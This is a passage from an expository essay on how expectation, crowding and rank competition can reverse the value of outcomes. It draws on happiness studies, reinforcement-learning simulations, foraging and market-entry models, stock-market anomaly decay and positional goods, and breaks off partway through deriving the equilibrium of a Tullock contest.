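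Surprise therefore mattered, but the result mattered about four times as much. Expected good news still felt much better than bad news, whether expected or not. In another of their studies, 24 volunteers also thought that an expected $1,500 raise would feel better than an expected $1,000 raise. Expectation seems able to reverse the felt ranking of two outcomes when they are close in value and one is much more surprising, as with the $5.40 and $9.70 wins. None of these studies suggests that a large prize will feel worse than a small one just because people expect it.

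The effect may also vary between cultures. *Surprise: a belief or an emotion* (2012), a later paper on decision affect theory, reports that emotional reactions to surprise differ across cultures and can change when people see an unexpected event as good luck rather than chance.

### Why earnings rose and happiness did not

The gambling experiments measured feelings about single results. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) instead tracked people's general happiness while they won and lost money. In a brain scanner, 26 volunteers made 150 choices between a safe option and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness on a slider. They began with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51. Their average happiness was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the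 end, a difference that could be due to chance.

What predicted happiness was how recent results compared with expectations. In the researchers' model, a gamble affects happiness through its expected value, EV, and through the prediction error, which is the reward minus EV:

effect of a gamble = w₂ × EV + w₃ × (reward − EV)

Each w is a weight that the researchers estimated from the ratings. The prediction error for a gamble with two outcomes equals the news value of the result, measured in money. For example, a gamble that pays £2 or nothing with equal probability has an expected value of £1, so winning it produces a prediction error of £1, which is (1 − 0.5) × £2.

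Both weights were positive, so people felt happier as soon as they had chosen a promising gamble, even if they never saw the result. But w₃ was larger than w₂, so a higher expectation reduced the total effect of any given reward. Suppose w₂ is 1 and w₃ is 3. If the alternative to winning £2 was winning nothing, the expected value was £1 and the win adds 4 to happiness. If the alternative was losing £2, the expected value was zero and the win adds 6.

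The effects also faded quickly, so steady earnings did not accumulate into happiness. For the average volunteer, a reward from five choices ago had 8 per cent of the effect of one just received. The full model, which also includes safe rewards, explained about 47 per cent of the variation in a volunteer's ratings.

Rutledge and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 people who could always see their total earnings, in case the first group had lost track. The model worked again, though people who earned more now became slightly happier. The researchers also built a short version into a phone game, which 18,420 people played without pay. Players' points rose during the game, but their average happiness did not. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, 2021) reported a preregistered replication. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas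 of replication studies, lists it as having mostly confirmed the results.

Later work raises doubts about one part of the model. When a bigger prize is also less expected, it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to its size or its improbability. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness depended on how surprising it was to win at all, not on the error in the predicted amount. In terms of news value, 1 − p affected happiness in this task but d did not.

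If people get used to winning over the course of a game, they may also get used to a higher salary. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill, and Rutledge and colleagues suggest that their model would produce it if people kept updating their expectations. This extrapolates from half an hour of small gambles. If it is right, whether a prize has become worse depends on why someone wanted it. The higher salary would be worth less to someone who wanted it for the pleasure of receiving it, but not to someone who wanted it to pay the rent.

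### Simulated agents that habituate and compare

Habituation looks like a pure loss, but it may help with learning. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a simulated agent finds out by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agents moved around a grid of squares in search of food, which gave a reward of 1. They learned from an altered reward with three parts:

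altered reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The second part makes an agent habituate, because Q rises as the agent learns to expect a reward. The third compares every reward with the same standard, ρ. The researchers judged every agent by the objective reward it collected, regardless of how it learned.

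In the simplest environment, an agent could stay on the food once it had found it. Over 2,500 steps, agents that learned only from the objective reward collected 1,322 on average. Agents that used only habituation did little better, with 1,447, while agents that used only the comparison collected 2,097. With an aspiration level of 0.9, the comparison gave each empty square a value of −0.9, so untried squares looked better than familiar ones and the agent kept exploring.

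Habituation was more useful when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Ordinary agents collected 840 over 5,000 steps, comparing agents 2,669, and agents that both compared and habituated 2,846. A simpler simulation with four squares in a row helps explain the difference. An ordinary agent that sits on the food gradually comes to value that square at 100, because it adds up the future rewards it expects there. When the food disappears, the agent takes a long time to lower such a high estimate, so it stays on the empty square. An agent that habituates and compares never values the square at much more than 1, so it leaves soon after the food disappears.

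The altered reward can also do harm. In a larger grid, where food was harder to find and eating it sent the agent elsewhere, agents that only compared did worse than those that also habituated. In a version where eating always returned the agent to its starting square, an agent that only compared had been disappointed on that square so often that it began to avoid the food. In one run it learned to take three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding habituation prevented this, because an agent that already expects little from the starting square finds it no worse than expected.

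Dubey and colleagues treat the altered reward as a rough measure of the agent's happiness, and by that measure the most successful agents were moderately unhappy. An agent with a very low aspiration level would count as happy on empty squares and would probably never find the food. This measure is far removed from human feelings. The successful agents also had an advantage that people lack, because the researchers searched for the weights and aspiration levels that worked best in each environment. Performance fell when the aspiration level was too high or too low. The simulations make it plausible that habituation has benefits, but they can't show that people evolved it for that reason.

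### Novelty bonuses

The comparing agents explored because familiar squares looked bad. Designers can also make unfamiliar places look good, by adding a bonus that depends on how often the agent has been there. A common form of this count-based bonus is

learning reward = r + β ÷ √N

where N is the number of visits to a place, including the present one, and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

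Suppose an agent knows a room that gives an objective reward of 0.2 per visit, and has been there so often that its bonus is nearly zero. It then discovers an empty room, where the objective reward is always zero. At first the empty room gives the higher learning reward, but by the twenty-fifth visit its bonus has fallen to 0.2, and after that it ranks below the familiar room. The designer wants this reversal. Early visits help the agent find out whether the room contains anything, and the bonus shrinks because each further visit is likely to reveal less.

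A habituated agent reacts strongly if a familiar reward suddenly doubles or disappears, but a count-based novelty bonus depends only on the number of visits. It gives an agent no reason to recheck a room it has visited ten thousand times, even if somebody has since put food there. The designer has to let old counts fade if the environment is likely to change.

The bonus also depends on what counts as the same place. In a video game, the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so counting only exact matches would treat nearly every screen as new. Designers therefore estimate how similar a screen is to earlier ones. If the estimate is poor, an agent may stop in front of a television showing random static, because every picture counts as new and the bonus never runs out.

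## Crowding by people who pursue the same opportunity

A simulated agent that finds food on an empty grid can eat all of it. If a hundred agents find the same food and share it equally, each gets a hundredth, so reaching the food is a worse outcome even though the food is as good as before. The first agents to arrive lose as much as the last. By contrast, the spread of degrees earned by cramming lowered the average worth of a degree but left degrees earned by study as valuable as ever.

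How much people lose to crowding depends on what other opportunities they have. A standard ecological model of this choice predicts that crowding will reduce the value of a better opportunity until it equals that of the alternatives, but not below that.

### The ideal free distribution

Fretwell and Lucas introduced the model in 1970 to explain how birds spread out over habitats of different quality, and called the result the ideal free distribution. In *Congestion Models of Competition*, Milchtaich (1995) explains that animals are "ideal" if they settle only where they will do best, given how many competitors are there. They are "free" if they can enter any habitat on the same terms as its residents, with no loss from travel and no interference. The model would not fit a species in which each pair defends one of a limited number of nesting sites.

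When one habitat offers more than another, animals move to it, and it gets worse as it fills. The movement stops when all the occupied habitats are equally good and no empty one is better. Milchtaich's model assumes only that crowding makes every habitat worse, whether quickly or slowly, and whether through hunger, disease or predators.

Suppose 100 people go berry-picking. One field has 1,000 kilos of berries and the other 500, and the pickers in each field share its berries equally. If x people choose the richer field, both fields pay the same when

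1,000 ÷ x = 500 ÷ (100 − x)

This gives x = 66⅔, and each picker gets 15 kilos. The richer field has two thirds of the berries, so two thirds of the pickers go there.

| Pickers in the richer field | Pickers in the poorer field | Kilos each in the richer field | Kilos each in the poorer field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 67 | 33 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 12.5 | 25 |

With 67 pickers in the richer field and 33 in the poorer one, each picker in the poorer field gets slightly more, but only because the number of pickers in each field must be whole. Anyone who moved there would become its 34th picker and get 14.7 kilos, less than they got in the richer field. With 80 and 20 pickers, the ranking has clearly reversed. A place in the richer field, which has twice as many berries, is then worth half as much as a place in the poorer one.

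This reversal doesn't reduce the total harvest, which is still 1,500 kilos, an average of 15 per picker. Compared with an equal split, each of the 80 people in the richer field gets 2.5 kilos less, and each of the 20 in the poorer field gets 10 more. The group as a whole would lose only if crowding also caused damage or wasted effort, for instance if the pickers trampled the bushes or fought over them.

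### What it takes to overshoot

If people arrive one at a time, can see how full each field is and are free to move, the richer field stops filling at about 67. It reaches 80 only if another 13 people enter when it already gives each person less than the alternative, so crowding alone doesn't produce the last row of the table.

Too many pickers might move to the better field because they are acting on old information. Suppose 50 pickers start in each field, and every day 30 of them move to whichever field yielded more per picker the day before. On the first day the richer field yields 20 kilos per picker and the poorer one 10, so 30 people move to the richer field. On the second day the richer field yields 12.5 kilos per picker and the poorer one 25, so 30 people move back. The ranking then reverses every day. If only one person moved each day, the number of pickers in the richer field would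 rise slowly to 67 and then alternate between 67 and 66.

A decision that takes years to carry out has the same problem. School-leavers who choose a degree based on what its graduates earn now don't find out how many others made the same choice until they have all graduated.

Poor information is not enough by itself, however. A picker who can't tell the fields apart and chooses at random is as likely to go to the poorer field as to the richer one. Mistakes of this kind send too many people to the poorer field, so the richer field remains the better choice. Pleskac, Conradt and colleagues (2018), in *The ecology of competition*, a preprint of an article that *Psychological Review* published in 2021, describe the effect with an exponent:

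number of competitors ∝ (amount of resources)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When α is 1, competitors distribute themselves in exact proportion to the resources. When α is below 1, they spread out more evenly than the resources do. Pleskac and colleagues cite a review of 52 animal studies in which an α of 0.66 best fitted the results. If berry-pickers behaved like those animals, about 61 would choose the richer field and get 16.4 kilos each, while the other 39 would get 12.8 kilos each.

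The ranking reverses only if α is above 1, which requires most people to make mistakes in the same direction. This could happen if all the pickers had read the same guidebook, which recommended the richer field and didn't mention how many other people had read it. The animal evidence suggests that competition for food doesn't usually lead to overshooting. But those animals could mostly see the food and move to it within minutes or days, so the evidence may have little bearing on careers or investments.

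Pleskac and colleagues list many cases that roughly fit the basic model, including ducks feeding on bread in a pond, pike in lakes and bumblebees among flowers. Fishing boats spread out until the catch for a given effort is about the same everywhere. People in foraging experiments and job applicants have behaved similarly.

### Why bigger prizes come with smaller chances

Pleskac and colleagues use the model to explain a common observation, that large rewards are hard to get. They split the resources in a patch into the number of items, m, and the size of each item, s. If the number of competitors, n, matches total resources, then

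n ∝ m × s

A competitor's chance of getting an item, p, rises with the number of items and falls with the number of competitors:

p ∝ m ÷ n

Substituting the first expression into the second gives p ∝ 1 ÷ s. An item twice as large is half as likely.

Suppose the berries come in indivisible baskets, and no picker may take more than one. The richer field has 20 baskets of 50 kilos, and the poorer field has 20 baskets of 25 kilos. With 67 people in the richer field, each has a 20/67, or about 30%, chance of getting a basket. With 33 in the poorer field, the chance is about 61%. Both fields are still worth about 15 kilos per picker on average. The link between high rewards and low chances is therefore another form of the same equality, and doesn't show that the larger prize has become a bad choice.

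As more people compete for a prize, each competitor's chance of winning it falls, but the chance that somebody wins it rises. This happens, for example, when a mathematical problem carries a single prize, each person who works on it has an independent 10% chance of solving it, and those who succeed draw lots if there are several.

| People working on the problem | Chance that somebody solves it | Chance that a given person wins the prize |
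|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 2.0% |

So many people now pursue the prize that someone will almost certainly win it, but each person who was already trying has become unlikely to. A newcomer still raises her own chance from zero to about 2% by joining, and slightly lowers everyone else's. Anyone who wants the problem solved should welcome the crowd, though someone choosing a problem to work on may want to avoid it.

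Pleskac and colleagues examine what happens when each of the theory's conditions fails. Size and chance are not linked when a resource is as plentiful as air, or when competitors haven't had time to redistribute themselves. If every field contains large and small baskets, people can't go where the large ones are, and in simulations with the most mixing, every size was equally easy to get. The link holds among people of equal ability, but a strong competitor may have a better chance of a large prize than a weak competitor has of a small one.

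Several of these failures affect small prizes more than large ones. In a simulated landscape of 200 patches with few competitors and few resources, the chances of getting one of the smallest prizes varied 3.6 times as widely as the chances of getting one of the largest. Large prizes were consistently hard to get, but small ones were not always easy, so pursuing a small prize doesn't guarantee a good chance of getting it.

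Pleskac and colleagues report that the link between larger prizes and lower chances of winning weakened in some conditions but never reversed. A rank reversal, in which the larger prize becomes the worse one to try for, would instead require the chance of a prize to fall by a larger factor than its size rises, as when a prize twice as large is only a third as likely. With an α of 0.66 and equal numbers of items, a prize twice as large is about 37% less likely, so it remains the better one to try for. The theory limits α to values between 0 and 1 for imperfect competitors, so its formula for them rules out a rank reversal by assumption.

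### Evidence from bets, bulls and journals

Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, examined real choices in six settings and found that larger rewards came with smaller chances of getting them in all six. Crowding is only one of the reasons for this link.

| Setting | Reward | Chance | Likely cause of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette | Payout on a bet | The bet wins | The casino sets nearly fair payouts |
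| 34,443 bets on British horse races | Payout on a bet | The horse wins | The market sets nearly fair odds |
| Life insurance at an American university | Payout per dollar of premium | The insured person dies | The insurer sets nearly fair premiums |
| Bull semen for dairy farms | Expected gain in farm profit | The cow conceives | Sellers drop samples that are poor in both respects |
| Psychology journals | Impact factor, a measure of citations | The journal accepts a paper | Leading journals attract more papers than they can print |
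| Ultimatum game | Share of the money that one player proposes to keep | The other player accepts the split | People reject splits they consider unfair |

Journals are the closest match to the berry-picker example. Across 285 journals, those with higher impact factors tended to have lower acceptance rates, but the estimated correlation was weak (−0.26). Differences in ability may partly explain why it was weak, since authors who submit to a leading journal are not a random sample of all authors.

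The bulls are an example of how a similar correlation can appear without competition among the farmers. The correlation between profit and conception was −0.39 in one company's catalogue, but only −0.13 among all 1,905 bulls from which such companies choose. Most of the link seems to come from the companies' choice of what to sell. A correlation between high reward and low chance of success is therefore weak evidence of crowding unless one knows how the options were selected.

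Pleskac and Hertwig also proposed that people use the link as a rule of thumb, the risk–reward heuristic. If a $2 ticket offers a $20 prize and nobody states the odds, a person using the heuristic assumes that the chance of winning is 2/20, or 10%. To test this, they offered 138 students the chance to pay $2 to try to win $2.50, $4, $10 or $20. Students who saw larger prizes gave lower estimates of their chances, as the heuristic predicts. The same happened with 196 people who considered hypothetical bets online.

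But the estimates didn't fall far enough. People overestimated their chance of winning a large prize and underestimated their chance of winning a small one, compared with the odds that would make each bet fair. In the student experiment, the researchers made both bets fair, but 58% paid to play for $2.50 and 85% paid to play for $20.

In *A new test of the risk-reward heuristic*, Skylark and Prabhu-Naik (2018) reversed the question by telling people the chance of winning and asking them to guess the prize. In two online experiments, with 198 and 371 participants, people guessed smaller prizes when the chance was higher, roughly following the curve that the heuristic predicts. The guesses were also too high, and people who guessed higher were more willing to play. Skylark and Prabhu-Naik suggest that the overestimates may reflect optimism, or just noise, because a guess can be far too high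 but can't go below zero.

None of these participants was competing with anyone. But if people make the same error when they choose a career or a market, too many will pursue the largest prizes, knowing that their chances are small without realising how small. This would be the shared error that a rank reversal requires, but the experiments don't show that people make it outside lotteries.

### The El Farol problem

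People can also overshoot when they reason carefully about each other, because everyone has to decide before seeing what the others do. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a well-known example based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, and otherwise it is better to stay at home. They can't ask about each other's plans and know only how many people went in past weeks.

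A forecast that everybody shares can't be correct. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, they stay home and it is empty. People also have no obviously right way to predict next week's attendance from earlier weeks, so Arthur argued that they can't deduce what to do and have to rely on rules that have worked before.

He simulated this by giving each person a random set of simple rules for predicting attendance, such as using last week's figure, the average of the last four weeks, or the figure from five weeks ago. Each week, everyone followed whichever of their own rules had been the most accurate so far. Average attendance always settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and the rest fewer, but the specific rules in use kept changing.

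Arthur's explanation is that errors correct themselves. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would go. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look accurate, more people would follow them, and attendance would rise. Regular cycles disappeared for a similar reason. When several people expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier, they stayed home and there was no crowd.

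On average, crowding makes the bar about as good as staying at home, as in the ideal free distribution. In any one week the bar can be better or worse than home, because attendance keeps fluctuating. A person who goes on a night with 75 others experiences a rank reversal, and a person who stays at home when only 40 go experiences the opposite reversal. A rota that sent a different group of 59 people each week would avoid both outcomes and give everyone regular pleasant evenings, but it would require communication, which Arthur's example excludes.

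The result also depends on variety in the prediction rules. Arthur notes that if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. The bar would then always be worse than staying at home, and nobody would have a rule that predicted the crowding.

### Market-entry games in the laboratory

Experimental economists have studied real people in a similar situation. In a typical market-entry game, a group of players decide at the same time, and without talking, whether to enter a market. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, give a common formula for the payoffs. Staying out pays a fixed amount v, and entering pays

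v + r × (c − m)

where c is the market's capacity, m is the number of people who enter, and r sets how much each entrant matters. Suppose v is 10, r is 2 and c is 10. With 8 entrants, each gets 14. With 13, each gets 4 and would have done better to stay out.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If everyone makes a definite choice, the equilibria here have 9 or 10 entrants. With 10, entering and staying out both yield 10. With 9, each entrant gets 12, but a tenth would get only 10 and so has no reason to join. In another equilibrium, everyone enters at random with the same probability, (c − 1) ÷ (N − 1), where N is the number of players. In a group of 20, that probability is 9/19, or about 47%.

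This random equilibrium averages about 9.5 entrants, but chance alone would push the number above 10 in roughly a third of rounds. In those rounds, entrants would do worse than those who stayed out. The ranking of the two choices can therefore reverse often, even when every player knows the payoffs and chooses sensibly.

Groups in experiments come close to equilibrium on average. Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, ran games with 20 players and found that the total number of entrants quickly came into line with the market's capacity, although individual players followed very different policies. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports that these differences did not shrink with practice. The berry-pickers' choice more closely resembles a game in which players can enter one of two markets or stay out. Rapoport,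 Seale and Winter, in *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, found that players coordinated remarkably well in that game too, even though the capacities changed from round to round.

Duffy and Hopkins tested whether individual players would also settle down eventually. Two standard models of learning predict that they will, with some players always entering and the others always staying out. Most earlier experiments had been too short to check this or had kept changing the capacity, so Duffy and Hopkins ran 100 rounds without changing the game. Players who learned only their own payoff began to sort themselves this way just before the end. Telling players the payoff formula and the total number of entrants made little difference. When they could also see what every other player had done, they sorted themselves relatively quickly.

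The models predicted that this last piece of information would have no effect, since a player's payoff depends only on how many others enter. Perhaps players saw who always entered and decided not to compete with them. If so, knowing who enters may do more to help people avoid overshooting than knowing how many enter.

Players coordinate less well in some games. In *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, Seale and Olson (2001) found that players coped well with uncertainty about the capacity, but had trouble when the game included "legitimation", the population ecology term for early entrants making a new kind of business more acceptable. The first few entrants then make a market more attractive, so its popularity is at first a good reason to join. *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity* describes a market that can reward only a fixed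 number of firms. The payoffs made players compete hard for the few profitable places, and the groups didn't approach equilibrium even on average. Overcrowding thus seems most likely when payoffs drop suddenly at some number of entrants, or rise before they fall.

### Published patterns in the stock market

In financial markets, crowding works through prices. Suppose a share costs $100 and investors can expect it to be worth $110 in a year, a return of 10%, while a bank deposit pays 3%. Investors who notice this will buy the share, which raises its price. At $105 the expected return falls to 4.8%, and at about $106.80 it equals the deposit's 3%. If risk and trading costs don't matter, a well-informed buyer stops there. The share becomes worse than the deposit only if people keep buying at higher prices. At $112, the expected loss is 1.8%.

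Yudkowsky argued in *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009) that extrapolating from past results is good reasoning about coins but bad reasoning about markets. If a coin with an unknown bias has come up heads nine times in a row, a standard rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of heads on the tenth toss at 10/11. Watching the coin doesn't change its bias, but if everyone has seen a price rise nine times, they have already traded on what they saw, and the pattern may be gone. He made the same objection to people who say that share prices can only go down. If everybody agreed, nobody would buy at today's price, so the price would already have dropped to a level from which it could rise again.

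The argument holds only if other investors have noticed the pattern and can trade on it cheaply. It also doesn't apply to returns that compensate for risk, which can persist even if everybody knows about them.

In a 2016 *Journal of Finance* study, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested how much known patterns in share returns fade. They collected 97 company characteristics that academic papers had linked to later share returns. For each one, they tracked a strategy of buying the shares with high predicted returns and betting against those with low predicted returns. They then compared the strategy's returns in three periods: the years the original paper covered, the time between the end of those years and publication, and the time after publication.

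Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 10% a year in the original data would therefore have earned about 7.4% and then 4.2%.

McLean and Pontiff included the second period to account for a rival explanation, data mining. If researchers try hundreds of characteristics and publish the ones that worked best, some will have worked by luck, and their returns will drop in new data even if nobody reads the paper. That drop should appear before publication, when few investors knew about the result. McLean and Pontiff therefore took 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining and attributed the other 32 percentage points to investors who had learned from the research.

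Some of their other results support this reading. After publication, a strategy's returns moved more closely with those of other published strategies, as would be expected if the same investors had started using them all. Returns also fell less in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where fewer investors would have copied the strategy. The strategies with the highest original returns declined the most, but this is weaker evidence because luck in the original results would have the same effect.

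In 2020, Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller extended the comparison to 241 patterns in 39 countries. The United States was the only country with a reliable decline after publication. They took this as evidence that the patterns were real mispricing and that barriers to trading had preserved them in other countries. The result also makes the effect look less general than it does in the American figures alone.

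The results of a working paper by Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann, first circulated in 2022, fit less well with the view that publication attracts the crowd. They mechanically generated 29,000 accounting ratios and selected those that would have passed a conventional test of statistical significance in the years the published studies covered. After those years, the mined ratios kept about half of their original returns, much like the published ones. No journal had drawn attention to the mined ratios, so publication may not explain much of the decline in the published ones either. The original returns may have been partly luck, or investors may have found similar patterns for themselves and crowded in without the help of academics, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

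Before trading costs, the average strategy in McLean and Pontiff's data kept 42% of its original return, so even if crowding caused the whole decline, it did not make the strategy worse than doing nothing. But an investor whose trading costs exceeded the remaining return would have done better not to use the strategy.

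## Rank, rarity and the cost of contests

Competition over rank is harder to escape than an overcrowded trading strategy, which an investor can leave by putting her money elsewhere. If most families in a street build bigger houses, the others end up with the smallest ones, even though their own homes have not changed.

Fred Hirsch called such goods positional. He used the word broadly, to include things that lose worth through physical crowding, such as land for leisure. Robert Frank, an American economist who developed the idea, uses it more narrowly. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) defines a positional good as one whose utility depends on how it compares with others of its kind. When a purchase changes that comparison for other people, Frank calls the effect a positional externality. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in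 the decision.

Frank's example is a job interview. If some candidates wear expensive tailored suits, the rest make a weaker impression, so they have a reason to buy expensive suits too. Once everybody has one, they have all paid for a suit, but each candidate's chance of getting the job is the same as before.

For example, two equally good candidates compete for a job worth 100. A suit costs 20 and gives a candidate an 80% chance of getting the job if the other doesn't wear one. The table shows a candidate's expected payoff after subtracting the cost of any suit.

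| | Rival has no suit | Rival has a suit |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate buys no suit | 50 | 20 |
| Candidate buys a suit | 60 | 30 |

Buying a suit makes a candidate 10 better off whatever her rival does, so both buy and each expects 30 instead of 50. Buying remains the better option because going without a suit has become worse as well. The berry-pickers in an overcrowded field had good reason to leave it, but a candidate who gave up her suit would drop from 30 to 20, so neither can get back to 50 alone. A candidate with a suit now does worse than a candidate without one did before anybody bought one.

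*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) applies the argument to whole economies. Frank asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 square feet, and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. He says most people pick the smaller house, but most would also pick four weeks of holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. Frank concludes that houses are more positional than holidays, and that people therefore buy too much housing and take too little leisure. He compares this to an arms race, in which two countries give up domestic consumption to buy weapons and neither becomes safer. If position mattered equally for both goods, there would be no race, because getting ahead in one would mean falling behind in the other.

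Frank thinks spending by the rich sets off an "expenditure cascade". When top earners build larger houses, people just below them come to expect more, and so on down the income scale. The median new American house grew by about a third between 1980 and 2001, from under 1,600 square feet to over 2,100, while the median earner's income rose by only about 15% over a similar period. Easier mortgages or cheaper building could also have contributed, so the figures are weak evidence for a cascade. His point about schools is stronger because it doesn't depend on envy. In the United States, school budgets depend partly on local property taxes, so parents who want a school of average quality must buy a roughly average-priced house. When other families spend more on houses, these parents must spend more too or accept a worse school.

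### Asking people to choose between more and more than others

Frank's claims about what most people would choose are testable. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of people at Harvard's school of public health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half preferred the lower income. Respondents cared most about their relative position when it came to their own attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least when it came to holidays.

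A single choice of this kind reveals only whether position outweighs one particular sum of money. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, put a series of choices to 325 students at the University of Costa Rica. The students had to say which of two societies would be better for an imaginary grandchild. In one, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average was 360,000. In the other, the average was lower and the grandchild's income varied from question to question, so the researchers could see how much income a student would give up for a better position. One of their formulas for satisfaction is

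satisfaction = own income − δ × average income

where δ, the degree of positionality, is 0 for someone who cares only about what she has and 1 for someone who cares only about how far she is ahead. The mean δ for income was 0.40, and a second formula, based on ratios, gave 0.45. With a δ of 0.40, a raise of 100 that only one person receives is worth 100 to her, but if everybody receives it, each person gains 60. The raise loses a good part of its worth as it spreads, and still leaves everyone better off.

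The students also answered questions about particular goods. By the same formula, the median δ was between 0.46 and 0.66 for cars and housing, and below 0.24 for insurance and holidays. A gap of this size can reverse a ranking. If a house extension has a δ of 0.6 and is worth 100 to a family that alone builds one, each family gains only 40 when they all build. If extra holiday has a δ of 0.2 and is worth 70 to a family that alone takes it, each family gains 56 when they all take it. Each family does better by choosing the extension, whatever the others do, but they would all be better off if everyone chose the holiday. In general, when everyone acquires a good worth v, each person gains v × (1 − δ), so two goods with the same δ keep their order, as Frank argued.

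The estimates are less reliable than they look. Most answers fell at the extremes, with 44% of the students below 0.1 and 31% above 1. Taken literally, a degree above 1 means a person would be worse off if everybody's income rose in the same proportion, which is hard to believe of nearly a third of students. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some students may have saved effort by always choosing the higher income or always the better position, while others may have wanted to see themselves as people who do, or don't, care about status. The researchers also left out the 13.5% who answered the income questions inconsistently.

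People may also pick the "positional" answer for reasons unrelated to position. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, looked for such reasons in an online survey of 1,552 people in Germany, who could also say that they had no preference. Of these, 32.8% would rather get €3,000 a month while others got €2,000 than €4,000 while others got €6,000. The share choosing the relative advantage was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

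People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose relative advantage for every item except debt, which suggests that the questions measure what they are meant to. The link was weakest for leisure, where it disappeared when the researchers controlled for some of the other motives. People who believed that hard work brings success were more likely to choose the world with less leisure, perhaps because they simply wanted to work more.

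Other surveys broadly agree on which goods are positional. The French results in Grolleau and Saïd's *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (2008) were mostly consistent with the American ones. In a random Swedish sample, *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (2007) found that income and cars were highly positional on average and that leisure might not be positional at all. Health and safety were among the least positional matters in a 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway, which the blog post *Mea Culpa* summarises. But it is unclear how positional leisure is. On a comparable question about holidays, 20% of the Americans in the 1998 survey chose the relative advantage, compared with about half of the Costa Rican students. Frank's argument depends on the gap between income and leisure, which in Germany was less than eight percentage points.

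At least one experiment has tested this with real goods. In *See it to believe it*, a field experiment in Uruguay by Alves, Leites and Salas, 20-year-olds chose between jewellery and a mattress, each worth $350, after a friend had received something at random. Compared with people who didn't know what their friend had received, they chose differently if the friend had received the jewellery, but not if the friend had received the mattress. So people respond to what others have when they can see it, though the experiment doesn't measure how much they value position.

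### Snobs, bandwagons and telephones

Other people's purchases can also make a good more attractive. In 1950, the American economist Harvey Leibenstein named the two possibilities. In a snob effect, a person wants a good less because others have it, and in a bandwagon effect she wants it more. One can write both as

worth to one owner = a + k × m

where a is what the good would be worth if nobody else had it, m is the number of other owners, and k is negative for a snob and positive for someone who follows the crowd. Take a hat with an a of 10, next to another hat that is always worth 6. If k is −0.1, the first hat ranks below the second once more than 40 other people own it. If k is +0.1, the same 40 owners raise its worth to 14.

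Snob effects are partly self-limiting. When some snobs stop wearing the hat, it becomes more exclusive again, so the others have less reason to stop.

For a telephone, k is positive for practical reasons, because each new subscriber is another person to call. If each person one can reach is worth 1 and a messenger service is worth 50, the telephone is ahead by 10 with 60 other subscribers and by 150 with 200, so its popularity strengthens the original ranking. With fewer than 50 other subscribers, the messenger is better, and the first customers need some other reason to sign up. The externality here is a benefit. New subscribers make everyone else's telephone more useful but receive nothing for it, so too few people may join, whereas too many buy suits.

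Both effects can operate in the same group. *Positional and conformist effects in voluntary public good provision* models two people who contribute to something that benefits them both. One wants to give more than the other, and the other wants to match her. If both care strongly about status, each person's giving encourages the other to give. This can leave them better off overall, but only if they don't have too much to give and the first person's concern for status isn't excessive. Whether competition for rank is wasteful therefore depends on what the competitors spend their money on.

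### A prize that its competitors use up

The job in the interview example was worth 100 throughout, and the candidates lost out because of what they spent trying to get it. Economists call this a contest, in which several people make efforts they can't recover and only one gets the prize. In the simplest version, which comes from the American economist Gordon Tullock, each unit of effort counts as one raffle ticket.

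Let V be the value of the prize, x one player's spending and Y the total spending of all her rivals. Her chance of winning is x ÷ (x + Y), so on average she gains

V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

She should keep spending as long as one more unit raises her expected winnings by more than 1. The rate at which her winnings rise is the derivative of the first term, so she stops when

V × Y ÷ (x + Y)² = 1

If there are n identical players, they all reason in the same way and spend the same amount. Y is then (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Substituting these gives V(n − 1)x ÷ (n²x²) = 1, and therefore

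x = V(n − 1) ÷ n²

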